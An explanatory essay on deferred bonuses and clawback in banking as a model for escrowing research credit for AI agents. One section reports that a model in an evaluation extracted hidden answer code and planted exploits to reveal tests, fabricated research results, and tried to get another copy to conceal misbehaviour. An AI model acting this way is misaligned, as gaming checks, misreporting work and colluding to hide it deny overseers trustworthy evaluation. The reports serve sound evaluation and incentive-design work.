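# Deferred Bonuses and Clawback in Banking as Models for Escrowed Research Credit for AI Agents

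## Why pay is held back, in banks and in research

Banks pay many of their traders, lenders and executives a fixed salary and allowances, plus variable pay (mostly bonuses) that depends on performance. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, regulators in the main financial centres made banks hold back part of the variable pay of their material risk takers, the employees whose decisions can materially affect the bank's risk, and release it over several years. If losses or misconduct come to light in the meantime, the bank can cancel what it still holds and, in some cases, demand back what it has already paid.

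A few writers have recently proposed holding back credit in a similar way for research agents, which are AI systems that plan, run and report research tasks with little step-by-step human direction. An agent's claim can score well when first evaluated and fail when someone repeats the work, much as a loan can look profitable in the year a banker makes it and default later. Unlike the banking rules, which have a legal and empirical record, the research version is still mostly proposal and analogy.

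In banking, deferral means holding back part of an awarded bonus and paying it over later years. A deferred award vests when it becomes the recipient's own. Malus is the reduction or cancellation of an award before it vests, and clawback is the recovery of pay the bank has already handed over. Clawback is much harder in practice, because the bank has to get money back from someone who already has it instead of simply not paying.

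### A loss that arrives after the bonus

Suppose a trader runs $100 million of a bank's money. In an ordinary year the trader's strategy earns 2% more than a safe alternative, but each year there is a 5% chance that it loses 50% instead. Selling insurance against rare events has roughly this pattern of returns. The average result is 0.95 × 2% − 0.05 × 50%, or about −0.6% a year, so the bank would do better without the strategy. But the chance of three ordinary years in a row is 0.95³, or 86%, so anyone who judges the trader on a three-year record will most likely see a steady 2%. After ten years, the chance of a record without a 50% loss is still 60%.

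Now suppose the bank pays 10% of each year's extra profit as a bonus, and nothing in a bad year. The trader earns a $200,000 bonus in an ordinary year and an average of $190,000 a year over good and bad years, from a strategy that loses the bank an average of $600,000 a year before bonuses. A colleague with a sound strategy that adds 1% every year with no hidden risk gets $100,000 a year.

Economists call the trader's situation risk-shifting, because the trader gets the gains from the risk while the losses fall largely on others or come later. This can do harm even if the trader is honest and doesn't know about the 5%. A bank that promotes people on their yearly results will give more money to whoever has the better record, and most of the time that is the trader with the hidden risk.

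Deferral lets the bank see more of the evidence before it pays. If the bank holds each bonus for three further years and cancels it if the big loss arrives in that time, a bonus is paid out 86% of the time. The trader's average falls from $190,000 to about $163,000, still well above the colleague's $100,000. On these invented numbers, three years of deferral weakens the bad incentive but does not reverse it, because the trader can lose only the bonuses while the bank can lose $50 million.

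### Whether pay caused the 2008 crisis

Regulators were fairly sure that something like this had happened on a large scale. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies, adopted principles on pay in 2009 in order to reduce incentives for excessive risk. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, said in 2014 that pay schemes had "overvalued the present and heavily discounted the future", a line that Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, set at the head of their paper. (They use "clawback" for the cancelling of unvested bonuses, which is malus in the terms above.)

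The evidence is more mixed than the regulators' confidence suggests. Sceptics of the view that bonuses led bankers to take excessive risks pointed out that the executives lost fortunes too. The chief executive of Lehman Brothers held shares that had been worth $931 million at their peak and became worthless when the firm filed for bankruptcy in September 2008. His counterpart at Bear Stearns had a paper loss of over $900 million. The sceptics argued that people with that much to lose must have misjudged the risk rather than deliberately gambled with other people's money.

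In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) used securities filings from Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers to add up the cash, beyond salary, that the top five executives at each firm took out between 2000 and 2008.

| Top five executives, 2000–2008 (millions of January 2009 dollars) | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Net cash from selling shares and options | 1,106 | 850 |
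| Value left after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | 798 | 601 |
| Net gain | 664 | 413 |

(One sentence in the paper gives the two totals in billions by mistake, but its table has the correct unit.) So both teams made large net gains over the period in which long-term shareholders lost most of their money. The record earnings behind the bonuses had mostly disappeared, but neither firm's pay terms required anyone to return a bonus, and nobody did.

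Both firms in the paper already barred executives from selling share awards for five years. But the executives had served long enough that an old award unlocked every year, and they sold regularly. From 2000 to 2007, the executive team at each firm, excluding one early leaver per firm, sold more shares than it still held in 2008. This matters for any scheme built on delay, because locking each award did not keep the executives as a group from caring about the current year's share price.

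Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested whether chief executives' incentives at the end of 2006 predicted how 95 American banks fared in the crisis. Their main measure was how many dollars the chief executive would gain if the bank's shares rose by 1%. Dollar incentives one standard deviation higher went with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower over 2007–2008, the opposite of what we would expect if poor alignment with shareholders had caused the trouble. Neither the size of the cash bonus relative to salary nor stock options were reliably linked to performance.

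The banks' chief executives also did not sell their shares ahead of the crash. They lost an average of $31.5 million on those shares, though the median loss was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the executives took risks they wrongly believed were good for shareholders.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The loss figures for the 95 banks start at the end of 2006, so they leave out what the chief executives had cashed in before then, which the study of Bear Stearns and Lehman counted. Bebchuk and colleagues also say their evidence establishes that the executives had an incentive to take excessive risks, but not that the incentive drove their decisions. The finding on cash bonuses is probably the hardest to reconcile with the simple account that yearly bonuses made banks reckless. But a comparison between banks can't detect an effect that all of them shared, and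 the data cover only the highest-paid executives, not the traders and mortgage officers whom regulators also worried about.

The result for the 95 banks may also be what we should expect. Hoffmann and colleagues start from the fact that lenders expect governments to rescue failing banks, so bank shareholders can borrow cheaply and leave the public to cover part of the losses in a disaster. Shareholders then want more risk than is good for society, and a manager whose interests match theirs will take it. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Hoffmann and colleagues call bad pay contracts a symptom of this problem and excessive borrowing its root cause, for which the direct remedy is to make shareholders put up more of their own money. This is a serious objection to pay rules as a cure, but it leaves open whether deferral helps a little.

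I would not call pay a proven cause of the crisis, and the case for deferral doesn't strictly need it to be one.

 An incentive to take hidden risks is worth removing even if plain optimism did the damage last time, as Bebchuk and colleagues point out.

### The same problem in research

No one can test how bankers would have behaved in 2006 under different bonuses. Evidence is easier to get for research agents, because a tester can give an agent a task, score the result and examine how the agent got that score.

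A lucky experiment is the research counterpart of the trader's clean record. Suppose an agent runs independent tests of 20 ideas, none of which has any real effect, at the usual 5% significance level. The chance that no test gives a significant result is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. An agent that reports one such result and leaves out the other 19 tests appears to have made a discovery.

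An AI agent can easily run more than twenty experiments. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a way to audit research agents, uses the example of an agent that runs 87 experiments and reports one program with one score. The paper addresses a slightly different question, whether the experiments contributed anything to the result. But 87 independent tests of effects that don't exist would yield at least one significant result at the 5% level about 99% of the time.

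When the trader's loss comes, it shows up in the accounts whether or not anyone looks for it. A false finding can stay in the literature for years until it is exposed by replication, an independent repetition of the study to see whether the result appears again. Replication is a strong check because a new test will come out significant only about one time in twenty if there is no real effect, but somebody has to pay for it.

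A good score can come from luck or, less innocently, from reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used for reward without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The clearest recent case is in the evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol published in June by METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the tests consist of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

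METR detected cheating by Sol on these tasks at a higher rate than for any public model it had run on the same test set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) when it counted cheating attempts as failures, its normal practice, 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

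If Sol had been paid in proportion to its measured time horizon, its pay would have varied by a factor of more than twenty depending only on how cheating was treated. The tasks involved software rather than scientific claims, and METR thinks that prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. The behaviour also occurs in research, according to OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-5.6, which R&D World quotes on instances of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

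These are all cases of cheating that somebody caught. METR worries that a later model with a cleaner record may only have learned to evade the monitoring, and the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This is a reason to have someone else check the work again later, before the credit becomes final.

### Earlier proposals for holding back research credit

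*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes credit as the currency of hiring, promotion, grants and reputation among human researchers. For an AI agent, research credit means whatever it receives for a claim, whether a training reward, a reputation score, computing budget or money. Research credit is escrowed when someone holds it back until the claim passes a later check, and cancels it if the claim fails. The hold period runs from when the agent makes the claim until the credit is released. Reversal means taking credit away, either before release (malus) or after it (clawback).

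*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) contains the closest published version of escrowed research credit. It sketches a market in which agents earn royalties on their findings. When a finding starts to earn, a smart contract (a program that moves money automatically once set conditions hold) locks part of the revenue in a "verification escrow". The market then offers an independent laboratory a bounty to repeat the experiment, and the agent gets the full amount only if the laboratory reproduces the result. If it doesn't, the system notifies everyone who has built on the finding. To stop agents and auditors from colluding to pass bad work and split the payout, the market would assign auditors at random and hide whose work they are checking. Colluders would lose their stakes and their permissions.

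This is deferred pay with a performance test, but it lacks the terms that take up most of a bank's pay policy. In the passage on escrow, Tomašev and colleagues don't specify what share to hold or for how long, and they don't make clear where the locked money goes after a failed replication. They do recognise a problem that banks mostly avoid. The contract can't be tied directly to what happens in a laboratory, so it depends on someone's report that the experiment worked, and people can fake reports. They suggest using instruments that cryptographically sign their own measurements.

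They also discuss paying for discoveries in retrospect, once their value is clear, with investors buying shares in the future payout early on. Those sales would give a laboratory cash to work with, but they would also let the originator sell the risk of being wrong, which deferral is supposed to make the originator keep.

In *Traxia*, Dogah (2026) proposes a publishing system run for and partly by AI agents, in which an agent stakes part of its reputation on a paper instead of having a reward held back. The agent takes a penalty in proportion to its stake if the paper is later retracted, and gets a bonus in the same proportion if enough replications succeed. Only retraction triggers the penalty, so a failed replication that doesn't lead to one would leave the stake intact. Dogah lists staking as proposed, not built, and reports no empirical results for any part of the system.

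Other proposals are less detailed. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) suggests a market in reviews and replications of individual claims, which would reward people for resolving uncertainty after publication, but its simulations did not include this market. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes escrow for AI agents in general. An agent would receive its reward only after verification is complete, and an agent that broke the terms would forfeit the reward and also pay a penalty. The paper leaves the detailed design for future work.

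Some of the infrastructure is further along in commercial use. According to *AgentValve* (2026), public registries where AI agents can build a reputation and request independent verification of their work have been running on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. It also cites measurements by Xiong and colleagues indicating that the reputation scores are very cheap to manipulate. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models agents that put up a stake and lose it if they cheat. A bigger stake may deter cheating, but it also makes honest work more expensive.

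None of these proposals includes a trial in which a research agent's credit was held back, then released or cancelled depending on the result of a replication. A laboratory may have run such a trial without publishing it, or published it somewhere less visible. For now, the case for escrowed research credit rests on the designs and whatever support the banks' experience provides.

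## What bank pay rules require

Bank regulators have had to settle details that the designs for escrowed research credit mostly leave open, such as how much to hold back and for how long. British regulators changed several of their rules in October 2025. This section starts with the 2009 international template, which is easier to understand, and then uses a £1 million bonus for a senior manager at a large British bank to show how the more detailed British rules fit together.

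### The international template

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) issued its principles on pay in April 2009. They were general, so in September the board added standards with specific numbers. According to these implementation standards for the *FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), a large bank should defer about 40% to 60% of the variable pay of its senior executives and other material risk takers, and more than 60% for those at the very top. The deferral should last at least three years. An award should vest no faster than pro rata, so a three-year award pays out at most a third each year. More than half of variable pay should be in shares or instruments linked to the share price.

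If the bank or the business line has a negative result in any year before vesting, the bank should take back the unvested part, even if nobody did anything wrong. (The board writes "clawed back", but this is malus.) This rule suits cases like that of the trader with the hidden 5% risk. Later rules give fault a much bigger role.

The board cannot make law, so its standards took effect only as national authorities and the European Union wrote them into their own rules.

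### Article 94 in the European Union

The EU's version is in Article 94 of the Capital Requirements Directive, which member states turn into national law. A bank must defer at least 40% of a material risk taker's variable pay, and at least 60% if the amount is "particularly high", for which the directive sets no figure. At least half of variable pay must be in shares or similar instruments, in both the deferred part and the part paid at once. All variable pay must be subject to malus or clawback. Each bank sets its own criteria for using them, but the criteria must cover staff who took part in conduct that caused the bank significant losses or who fell short of standards of fitness and propriety.

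The minimum deferral period was originally three to five years. *Directive (EU) 2019/878 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) amended the European Union's pay rules, and Mercer, a pay consultancy, summarises the change as a move to four to five years. The minimum for the top management of significant banks is now five years.

The same revision of the directive lets small banks skip deferral and payment in shares. Other banks can do the same for anyone whose variable pay is no more than €50,000 and no more than a third of their total pay. A risk taker with a €45,000 bonus would be exempt if their total pay were €150,000 but not if it were €120,000.

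The directive also caps variable pay at 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agree. A bank that can't raise bonuses may raise salaries instead, which reduces the share of pay it can defer and later cancel. The UK kept the cap after leaving the EU but dropped it in October 2023.

### Britain lengthens the wait, then shortens it

Britain wrote its own rules in a 2010 code. The current version, *Remuneration* in the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) Rulebook, still applies to pay awarded from 1 January 2011. The PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, shares the job of regulating bankers' pay with the Financial Conduct Authority.

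The code first applied the three-year minimum deferral. For performance years from 2016, senior managers had to wait up to seven years for their deferred bonuses, none of which could vest before the third anniversary of the award (CMS Law-Now, 2015). Risk managers at PRA-regulated banks had to wait five years and other material risk takers three, a concession by the regulators, who had originally proposed five years for all of them. Banks also had to be able to claw back a bonus for seven years from the award, or ten for a senior manager if an investigation was under way when the seven years ended.

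Nine years later the regulators cut the deferral period to four years for everyone. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025), the policy statement that made the change, gives competitiveness as one reason, since most other countries with such rules require shorter deferral. The PRA was also reassured by its own data, in which most bad outcomes came to light within four years. The regulators had first proposed five years for senior managers but shortened this to four after consultation.

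The rules became compulsory for performance years starting after 16 October 2025. For a bank whose year follows the calendar, that means 1 January 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Banks may also apply the new deferral terms to earlier awards that have not yet vested. For example, the last instalment of a bonus awarded in early 2022 on seven-year terms was due in 2029, but the bank could release the whole award in early 2026, because the four years required under the new terms had passed. If a regulator can shorten a hold period after an award is made, the period gives less assurance than its length suggests.

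### Who the British rules cover

Material risk takers include the board, senior management, and the heads of important business units and of control functions such as compliance and risk. Below these ranks, the PRA Rulebook also includes anyone who can approve or veto a loan worth at least 0.5% of the bank's core capital, provided this is at least £4.5 million. Banks must also consider the highest-paid 0.3% of their employees.

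Many of these people are now exempt from deferral. The old exemption was for variable pay of up to £44,000. Since October 2025, a bank can exempt anyone whose total pay is no more than £660,000, if no more than 33% of it is variable. Someone who earns £600,000, of which £180,000 is bonus, can have the whole bonus at once and in cash. The bank only has to be able to claw it back for one year. Respondents to the consultation wanted a looser test than 33%, but the PRA refused because people who depend more on a bonus have more reason to take bad risks for it.

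The deferral, malus and clawback rules do not apply to small banks. The limit is £4 billion in average assets, or £20 billion if the bank does little trading and meets some other conditions.

### What happens to £1 million

Suppose the bank awards a senior manager £1 million for 2026. It must first base the award on the results of the manager, the business unit and the whole bank, measured mainly by profits, and adjust it for risks that have not yet turned into losses. This adjustment should make the trader's 2% a year look less impressive if the bank has noticed the hidden 5%. Deferring part of the award is meant to deal with risks the bank has missed.

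Under the old rule, the bank had to defer 60% of a £1 million bonus, or £600,000, which vested in five parts from year three to year seven. Under the new rule, it must defer 40% of the first £660,000 (£264,000) and 60% of the remaining £340,000 (£204,000), for a total of £468,000. This can vest in four parts, starting after one year. The figures in the table are for a bank that defers only the required minimum and pays it in equal yearly instalments.

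| Years after the award | Old rule: paid or vested (£) | Old rule: still unvested (£) | New rule: paid or vested (£) | New rule: still unvested (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400,000 | 600,000 | 532,000 | 468,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 600,000 | 117,000 | 351,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 600,000 | 117,000 | 234,000 |
| 3 | 120,000 | 480,000 | 117,000 | 117,000 |
| 4 | 120,000 | 360,000 | 117,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 120,000 | 240,000 | 0 | 0 |
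| 6 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 120,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The manager used to wait an average of 3 years for each pound of this bonus, counting the part paid at once as a wait of zero. The average is now about 1.2 years. That is a cut of about 60%, compared with about 43% for the headline period, which fell from seven years to four. The average wait fell by a larger percentage mainly because vesting now starts after one year instead of three.

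The new way of calculating the deferred share also removed an oddity. The old 60% rate applied to the whole bonus once it passed £500,000, so a manager just below the line had £200,000 deferred and one just above it had £300,000. A slightly larger bonus meant about £100,000 less on the day. (The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) puts the old threshold at £660,000, but the policy statement gives that as the figure in the 2024 proposals and £500,000 as the rule then in force.)

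At least half of the £1 million still has to be in shares or similar instruments. The old rule required an even split between cash and shares in both the immediate and the deferred part, so the manager got £200,000 in cash on the first day. Now the bank can put more of the shares in the deferred part. If all £468,000 of that part is in shares, only £32,000 of the immediate part needs to be, and the manager can have £500,000 in cash straight away. The PRA argues that this makes the deferred part more sensitive to results, because shares automatically lose value when the bank does badly. That is true, but the deferred part is also smaller than it was under the old rule.

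Managers also used to have to keep their shares for 6 to 12 months after they vested, and the Bank of England counts this period when it describes a cut "from eight to four years". The new rules drop this requirement for deferred shares but keep a one-year holding period for shares paid upfront.

A manager usually has several unvested bonuses at once. If a manager is awarded a £1 million bonus every year, the bank holds £3 million of unvested pay just after each new award under the old terms, and £1.17 million under the new terms. This total matters more than any single award because the bank may cut pay from other years if it has already paid out the bonus for the year in which the trouble started.

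The regulators expect the reform to shift some pay from salaries back into bonuses, which would put more of it at risk. A shift in that direction is plausible, because bonuses are worth more to people who get them sooner. The policy statement doesn't estimate how large the shift will be. It would have to be large to make up the difference, since our manager would need a bonus of about £2.2 million every year to have £3 million at risk under the new rules.

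### What can cost the manager the money

The British rules distinguish sharply between pay the bank still holds and pay it has handed over. According to the PRA Rulebook, a bank should reduce an unvested award, as a minimum, when

- there is reasonable evidence that the employee misbehaved or made a material error,
- the bank or the business unit suffers a material downturn in its financial performance, or
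- the bank or the business unit suffers a material failure of risk management.

The bank must make all reasonable efforts to claw back pay, including from people who have left, in cases of misbehaviour, material error or a failure of risk management. The downturn is not a trigger for clawback, so bad results alone are not enough.

The cut to four years also shortened the time in which a bank can cancel part of a bonus without finding fault. Suppose the manager's division makes large losses four and a half years after the award, and an inquiry finds no misconduct, error or failure of risk management, only a reasonable risk that went wrong. Under the old rule, the bank would still have held £360,000 of the bonus and could have cancelled it. Under the new rule, it has paid out everything and has no duty to ask for any of it back. If the inquiry does find misconduct, the bank can still pursue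 the full £1 million, because clawback runs for at least seven years from the award, but it would have to recover all of it from the manager because there is nothing left to withhold.

The clawback period starts when the bonus is awarded rather than when it vests. Under the old rule, the last £120,000 vested in year seven, just as the ordinary clawback period ended, so the manager was effectively never exposed to clawback on it. The last instalment now vests in year four and stays open to clawback for three more years.

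For a senior manager, the bank can extend the seven years to at least ten if it notifies the manager before the seven years end. It can do this only if an investigation has already begun, either at the bank or at a regulator that has told the bank about it.

The rules on malus are phrased as what banks "should" do, and failing to follow them is only evidence that a bank has broken a broader rule, under which variable pay may vest only if the bank can afford it and performance justifies it. There is no formula for the size of a cut. In guidance that accompanies the rules, the Prudential Regulation Authority lists factors to consider, including fines, direct and indirect losses, harm to customers and damage to the bank's reputation. It also wants banks to let the person under investigation make their case, and to revisit a cut if the full cost turns out to be larger than first thought.

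This gives the remuneration committee, the group of non-executive directors who decide on pay, a lot of discretion. They can distinguish an unlucky manager from a careless one, but pay is cut only if people at the bank decide to cut it, sometimes for a colleague who brings in a lot of business.

#### The freeze during investigations

An instalment can vest before an investigation ends. In its guidance, the PRA therefore tells banks to freeze the vesting of all awards to anyone under an internal or external investigation that could lead to a cut. The freeze lasts until the investigation is over and the bank has told the person its decision. The bank can release part of the money earlier if it is certain it won't need to reduce that part.

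If someone raises a concern about our manager a month before the fourth anniversary, the bank holds the last £117,000 until the inquiry ends. The freeze existed before 2025, and the regulators now cite it as one reason why a shorter deferral is safe. It only works if somebody notices the problem before the award fully vests at the end of year four. If a concern comes up in year five, nothing from this award is left to freeze, though the concern may stop later bonuses from vesting.

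#### Cuts further up the management chain

Suppose a trader two levels below the manager committed the misconduct. Since October 2025, a bank's criteria for cutting pay must cover people who can reasonably be held responsible because of their role or seniority, even if they did nothing wrong themselves. When someone meets the criteria, the bank must consider a cut but does not have to make one.

The PRA's guidance describes three groups of people besides the culprit: those who knew or should have known about the problem and did too little; senior staff who are indirectly responsible for it, including those who set the bank's culture and strategy; and people in the control functions whose checks failed. If the failure was widespread, the bank can reduce the bonus pool of a whole unit or the whole firm.

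Respondents to the consultation supported the idea but asked what "reasonable" meant and how direct the connection had to be, for instance when a market shock had contributed to the loss. The Prudential Regulation Authority declined to set a threshold because banks' businesses differ too much. That reason is fair, but the rule is hard to enforce without a threshold, because a bank that considers a cut, records its reasons and decides against it has probably complied.

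### Ways around the rules

A manager with £468,000 at risk could insure against losing it, and the deferral would then have no effect on how the manager behaves. Banks must get employees to promise not to do this and must have a way to check that they don't. The PRA applies this rule to any deal in which a third party pays out when the bank cuts an employee's bonus. Tomašev and colleagues discuss selling shares in the future payout from a research finding, which would have a similar effect to insurance.

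Bankers could also avoid losing a deferred bonus by changing jobs. A bank usually cancels the unvested awards of someone who leaves for a competitor, and the competitor often replaces them with a "buy-out". Without further rules, a trader who suspected that an old position was about to lose money could move and receive a replacement bonus that didn't depend on that position.

British rules have closed most of this gap for buy-outs agreed since 2017. The buy-out can't be larger than the award it replaces or vest faster. The old employer monitors the former employee's record, and if it would have cut the award, it sends the new employer a reduction notice. The new employer must then make the cut or try to recover the money, without judging the case itself. But the old employer can give notice only for misbehaviour, material error or a failure of risk management. A downturn at the old bank therefore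 can't reduce the buy-out of a manager who has left, though a colleague who stayed could lose unvested pay.

At banks with more than £50 billion in assets, a contract term that breaks the deferral rules is void. The bank has to take reasonable steps to recover anything it has paid under that term.

### The United States

American banks have no binding deferral rule of this kind, although Congress ordered one in 2010. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law after the crisis, required six federal agencies to write it together. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024), the rule is supposed to prohibit incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risk-taking, either because the pay is excessive or because it could lead to a material loss. It would apply to institutions with at least $1 billion in assets, which would also have to disclose their incentive pay arrangements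 to their regulator.

The agencies published a full proposal in 2016 but never adopted it. It would have required the largest banks to defer 60% of their senior executives' bonuses for four years and to keep the power to claw them back for seven years after vesting. This would have been tougher in some ways than the present British rules, where the clawback period starts at the award.

Several of the agencies put the proposal forward again in 2024, but the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not join them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had joined, withdrew its support in March 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). By September 2025 the rule had moved from the government's short-term plans to its long-term ones. *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025), a post on a blog about executive pay, took this as the end of the rule for now. The law still requires the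 agencies to write the rule, but none appears to be treating it as urgent.

Supervisors had some influence without a rule. In guidance they developed in 2009 and 2010, they warned that pay that suits a bank's shareholders may still endanger the bank, according to the notice in the Federal Register. Hoffmann and colleagues make a similar argument about shareholders. The Federal Reserve (2011) then reviewed practice at large banks and found that they deferred, on average, more than 60% of senior executives' incentive pay, which was above the international guideline. So the share that American banks defer doesn't look low, at least for executives, but a bank could change its terms at any time without breaking a pay rule.

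The SEC did finish a clawback rule under a different section of the same law in October 2022. It covers the executive officers of listed companies in every industry, including banks. If a company has to correct its past accounts because of a material error, it must recover any pay its executives received above what the corrected figures would have given them. The rule applies to pay received during the three financial years before the correction became necessary.

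If an executive's bonus is 1% of profit and the company reports a profit of $500 million, the bonus is $5 million. If the company later finds that the profit was $400 million, it must recover $1 million, even if the executive had nothing to do with the accounts. There are narrow exceptions, such as when recovering the money would cost more than the amount owed. The company may not insure the executive against the loss.

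This rule leaves little to dispute compared with British clawback, because nobody has to decide who was at fault or what a fair cut would be. But it can be this mechanical only because it applies so narrowly. It doesn't reach traders or loan officers below executive rank, and it covers errors in the accounts, not risks that turn out badly. If a bank values a loan correctly in one year and the borrower defaults three years later, the executives keep their bonuses because the earlier accounts were right.

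## How long pay should be held back

Regulators have at various times required banks to hold back similar bonuses for three, four or seven years. Britain chose seven years for senior managers partly because a business cycle lasts about that long, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP16/24* (2024), the consultation paper that led to the latest reform. A parliamentary commission had asked for up to ten. These are reasonable rules of thumb, but they don't account for the disadvantages of a longer wait.

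In their 2022 paper, Hoffmann and colleagues model the tradeoff in delaying a bonus. The longer a bank waits to pay, the more it learns about how careful the manager was. But the manager values a late bonus less, so the bank has to promise a bigger one.

### What the bank learns by waiting

In the model, a manager decides once, at the start, how much effort to put into managing the bank's risks. Call this effort a. The bank can't observe it, but more effort makes the bank less likely to fail at every later date. The survival function S(t|a) is the probability that the bank is still in business at time t if the manager chose effort a. If the failure rate at time s is λ(s|a), then

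S(t|a) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s|a) ds).

In the simplest case, the bank has a constant failure rate of 1/a, where a is the average number of years until it fails. The probability that it survives at least t years is then S(t|a) = e^(−t/a).

If a careless manager's bank has a 5% chance of failing each year and lasts 20 years on average, while a careful manager's lasts 40, their chances of surviving the first year are 95.1% and 97.5%, so surviving that year is very weak evidence of care. The chances of surviving four years are 81.9% and 90.5%, and the chances of surviving seven are 70.5% and 83.9%.

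Hoffmann and colleagues measure this evidence by what they call informativeness, the derivative of log S with respect to effort:

I(t|a) = ∂log S(t|a)/∂a.

It is roughly the percentage by which one more unit of effort raises the chance of surviving until t. It starts at zero, because every bank is in business on the first day, and it grows with time. For a constant failure rate, the paper gives I = t/a. (Taking the derivative directly gives t/a², but this makes no difference to the payout date, because I is proportional to t either way.)

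Deferring pay is costly because the manager is more impatient than the shareholders. Shareholders discount future money at the market interest rate r, and the manager discounts it at r + Δr, where Δr measures the extra impatience. In an earlier model of the same problem, *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2015) justify this assumption by pointing out that employees usually find it harder to borrow than banks do. Employees also can't borrow against the deferred bonus itself, since that would undo its effect on their behaviour.

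If Δr is 0.25 a year, each pound the bank sets aside for a bonus is worth 78p to the manager today when the bonus is one year away, and 37p when it is four years away.

### The cheapest payout date

Survival is the best evidence of care in this model, so the cheapest contract pays a single bonus b at some date T if the bank has survived and nothing if it hasn't. What the bonus is worth to the manager today is

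B = b × S(T|a) × e^(−(r+Δr)T).

The manager adds effort until a little more of it costs as much as it gains. Extra effort raises B in proportion to I(T|a), so if c′(a) is the personal cost of a little more effort, the manager stops where

B × I(T|a) = c′(a).

The bank can therefore get the same effort from a less valuable bonus if it pays at a more informative date. But a bonus worth B to the manager costs the shareholders B × e^(ΔrT), because they are more patient. Substituting for B gives their total cost:

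W = c′(a) × e^(ΔrT) / I(T|a).

As T increases, the impatience term grows at the rate Δr and informativeness grows at the rate ∂log I/∂t. Waiting lowers the cost as long as informativeness grows faster, so the cheapest date is where the two rates are equal:

∂log I(t|a)/∂t = Δr.

If the failure rate is constant, I is proportional to t, so it grows at rate 1/t. The best payout date is then 1/Δr, which is four years for Δr = 0.25. The cost of providing the same incentive with a payout at date T is proportional to e^(ΔrT)/T.

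| Payout date (years) | Extra cost of the same incentive, compared with four years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 10 | 79% |

The cost barely changes between three and five years, so a bank doesn't need to get the date exactly right. Paying after seven years costs about the same as paying after two, but paying after one year is much worse.

The formula 1/Δr doesn't depend on the failure rate. When failures are rarer, each year without one is weaker evidence, but by the same proportion at every date, so the bank should respond with a larger bonus rather than a longer wait. This result assumes a constant failure rate and may not hold when the danger builds up over time.

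The best delay in the model depends on Δr, so the model doesn't support four years in particular. A Δr of 0.15 gives 6.7 years and 0.35 gives 2.9. Hoffmann and colleagues don't estimate Δr, and one of their charts uses 3, which would mean paying after four months if it were a yearly rate. But a wrong guess is less expensive than this range suggests. A bank that pays after four years spends about 12% more than necessary if the true value is 0.15, and 7% more if it is 0.35.

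### Managers who could work elsewhere

The formula 1/Δr holds only if the manager's outside option does not bind, which means that the bonus needed for good incentives is already attractive enough to keep the manager from leaving. If it isn't, the bank has to offer a more valuable package. A more valuable bonus also gives a stronger incentive, so the bank can pay it sooner. If U is the value of the outside option and c(a) is the manager's total cost of effort, the payout date is where

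I(T|a) = c′(a) / (U + c(a)).

Suppose the best time to pay a bonus would be after four years, but a competitor's offer forces the bank to double the value of the package. The bank then needs only half the informativeness to motivate the same effort. If the failure rate is constant, it pays after two years.

A bank may pay its managers early only because they have good offers from elsewhere. Early payment is therefore not in itself a sign that the bank wants them to take risks, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out in their plain-language summary.

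### What happens when a regulator sets a minimum

Holding a bonus back for longer may not make a manager more careful, even if nothing else in the contract changes. More is known by the later date, but the same bonus is worth less to the manager, who may also lose it through bad luck in the extra years. With an interest rate of 5%, a failure rate of 5% and Δr of 0.25, moving a bonus of fixed size from year four to year seven weakens the incentive by about 39%.

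In practice the bonus would not stay fixed, because shareholders write the contract and can change the bonus, the salary or both to get whatever level of care they are willing to pay for. A minimum deferral affects their choice only by making some contracts more expensive, so Hoffmann and colleagues treat it as a tax on the effort levels that those contracts produce. The tax raises care if it falls more heavily on low effort than on high effort.

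Suppose the manager can earn the equivalent of £1 million elsewhere and the personal cost of effort is small by comparison. Without regulation, the bank would get moderate care most cheaply by paying the bonus after two years, and high care by paying it after three. If the regulator imposes a longer wait, a less valuable bonus is enough to get the same level of care, and the bank makes up the rest of the £1 million in salary. The table gives the cost to the bank in today's money, again with a constant failure rate and Δr = 0.25.

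| Minimum deferral | Moderate care (£ thousand) | High care (£ thousand) | Extra cost of high care (£ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
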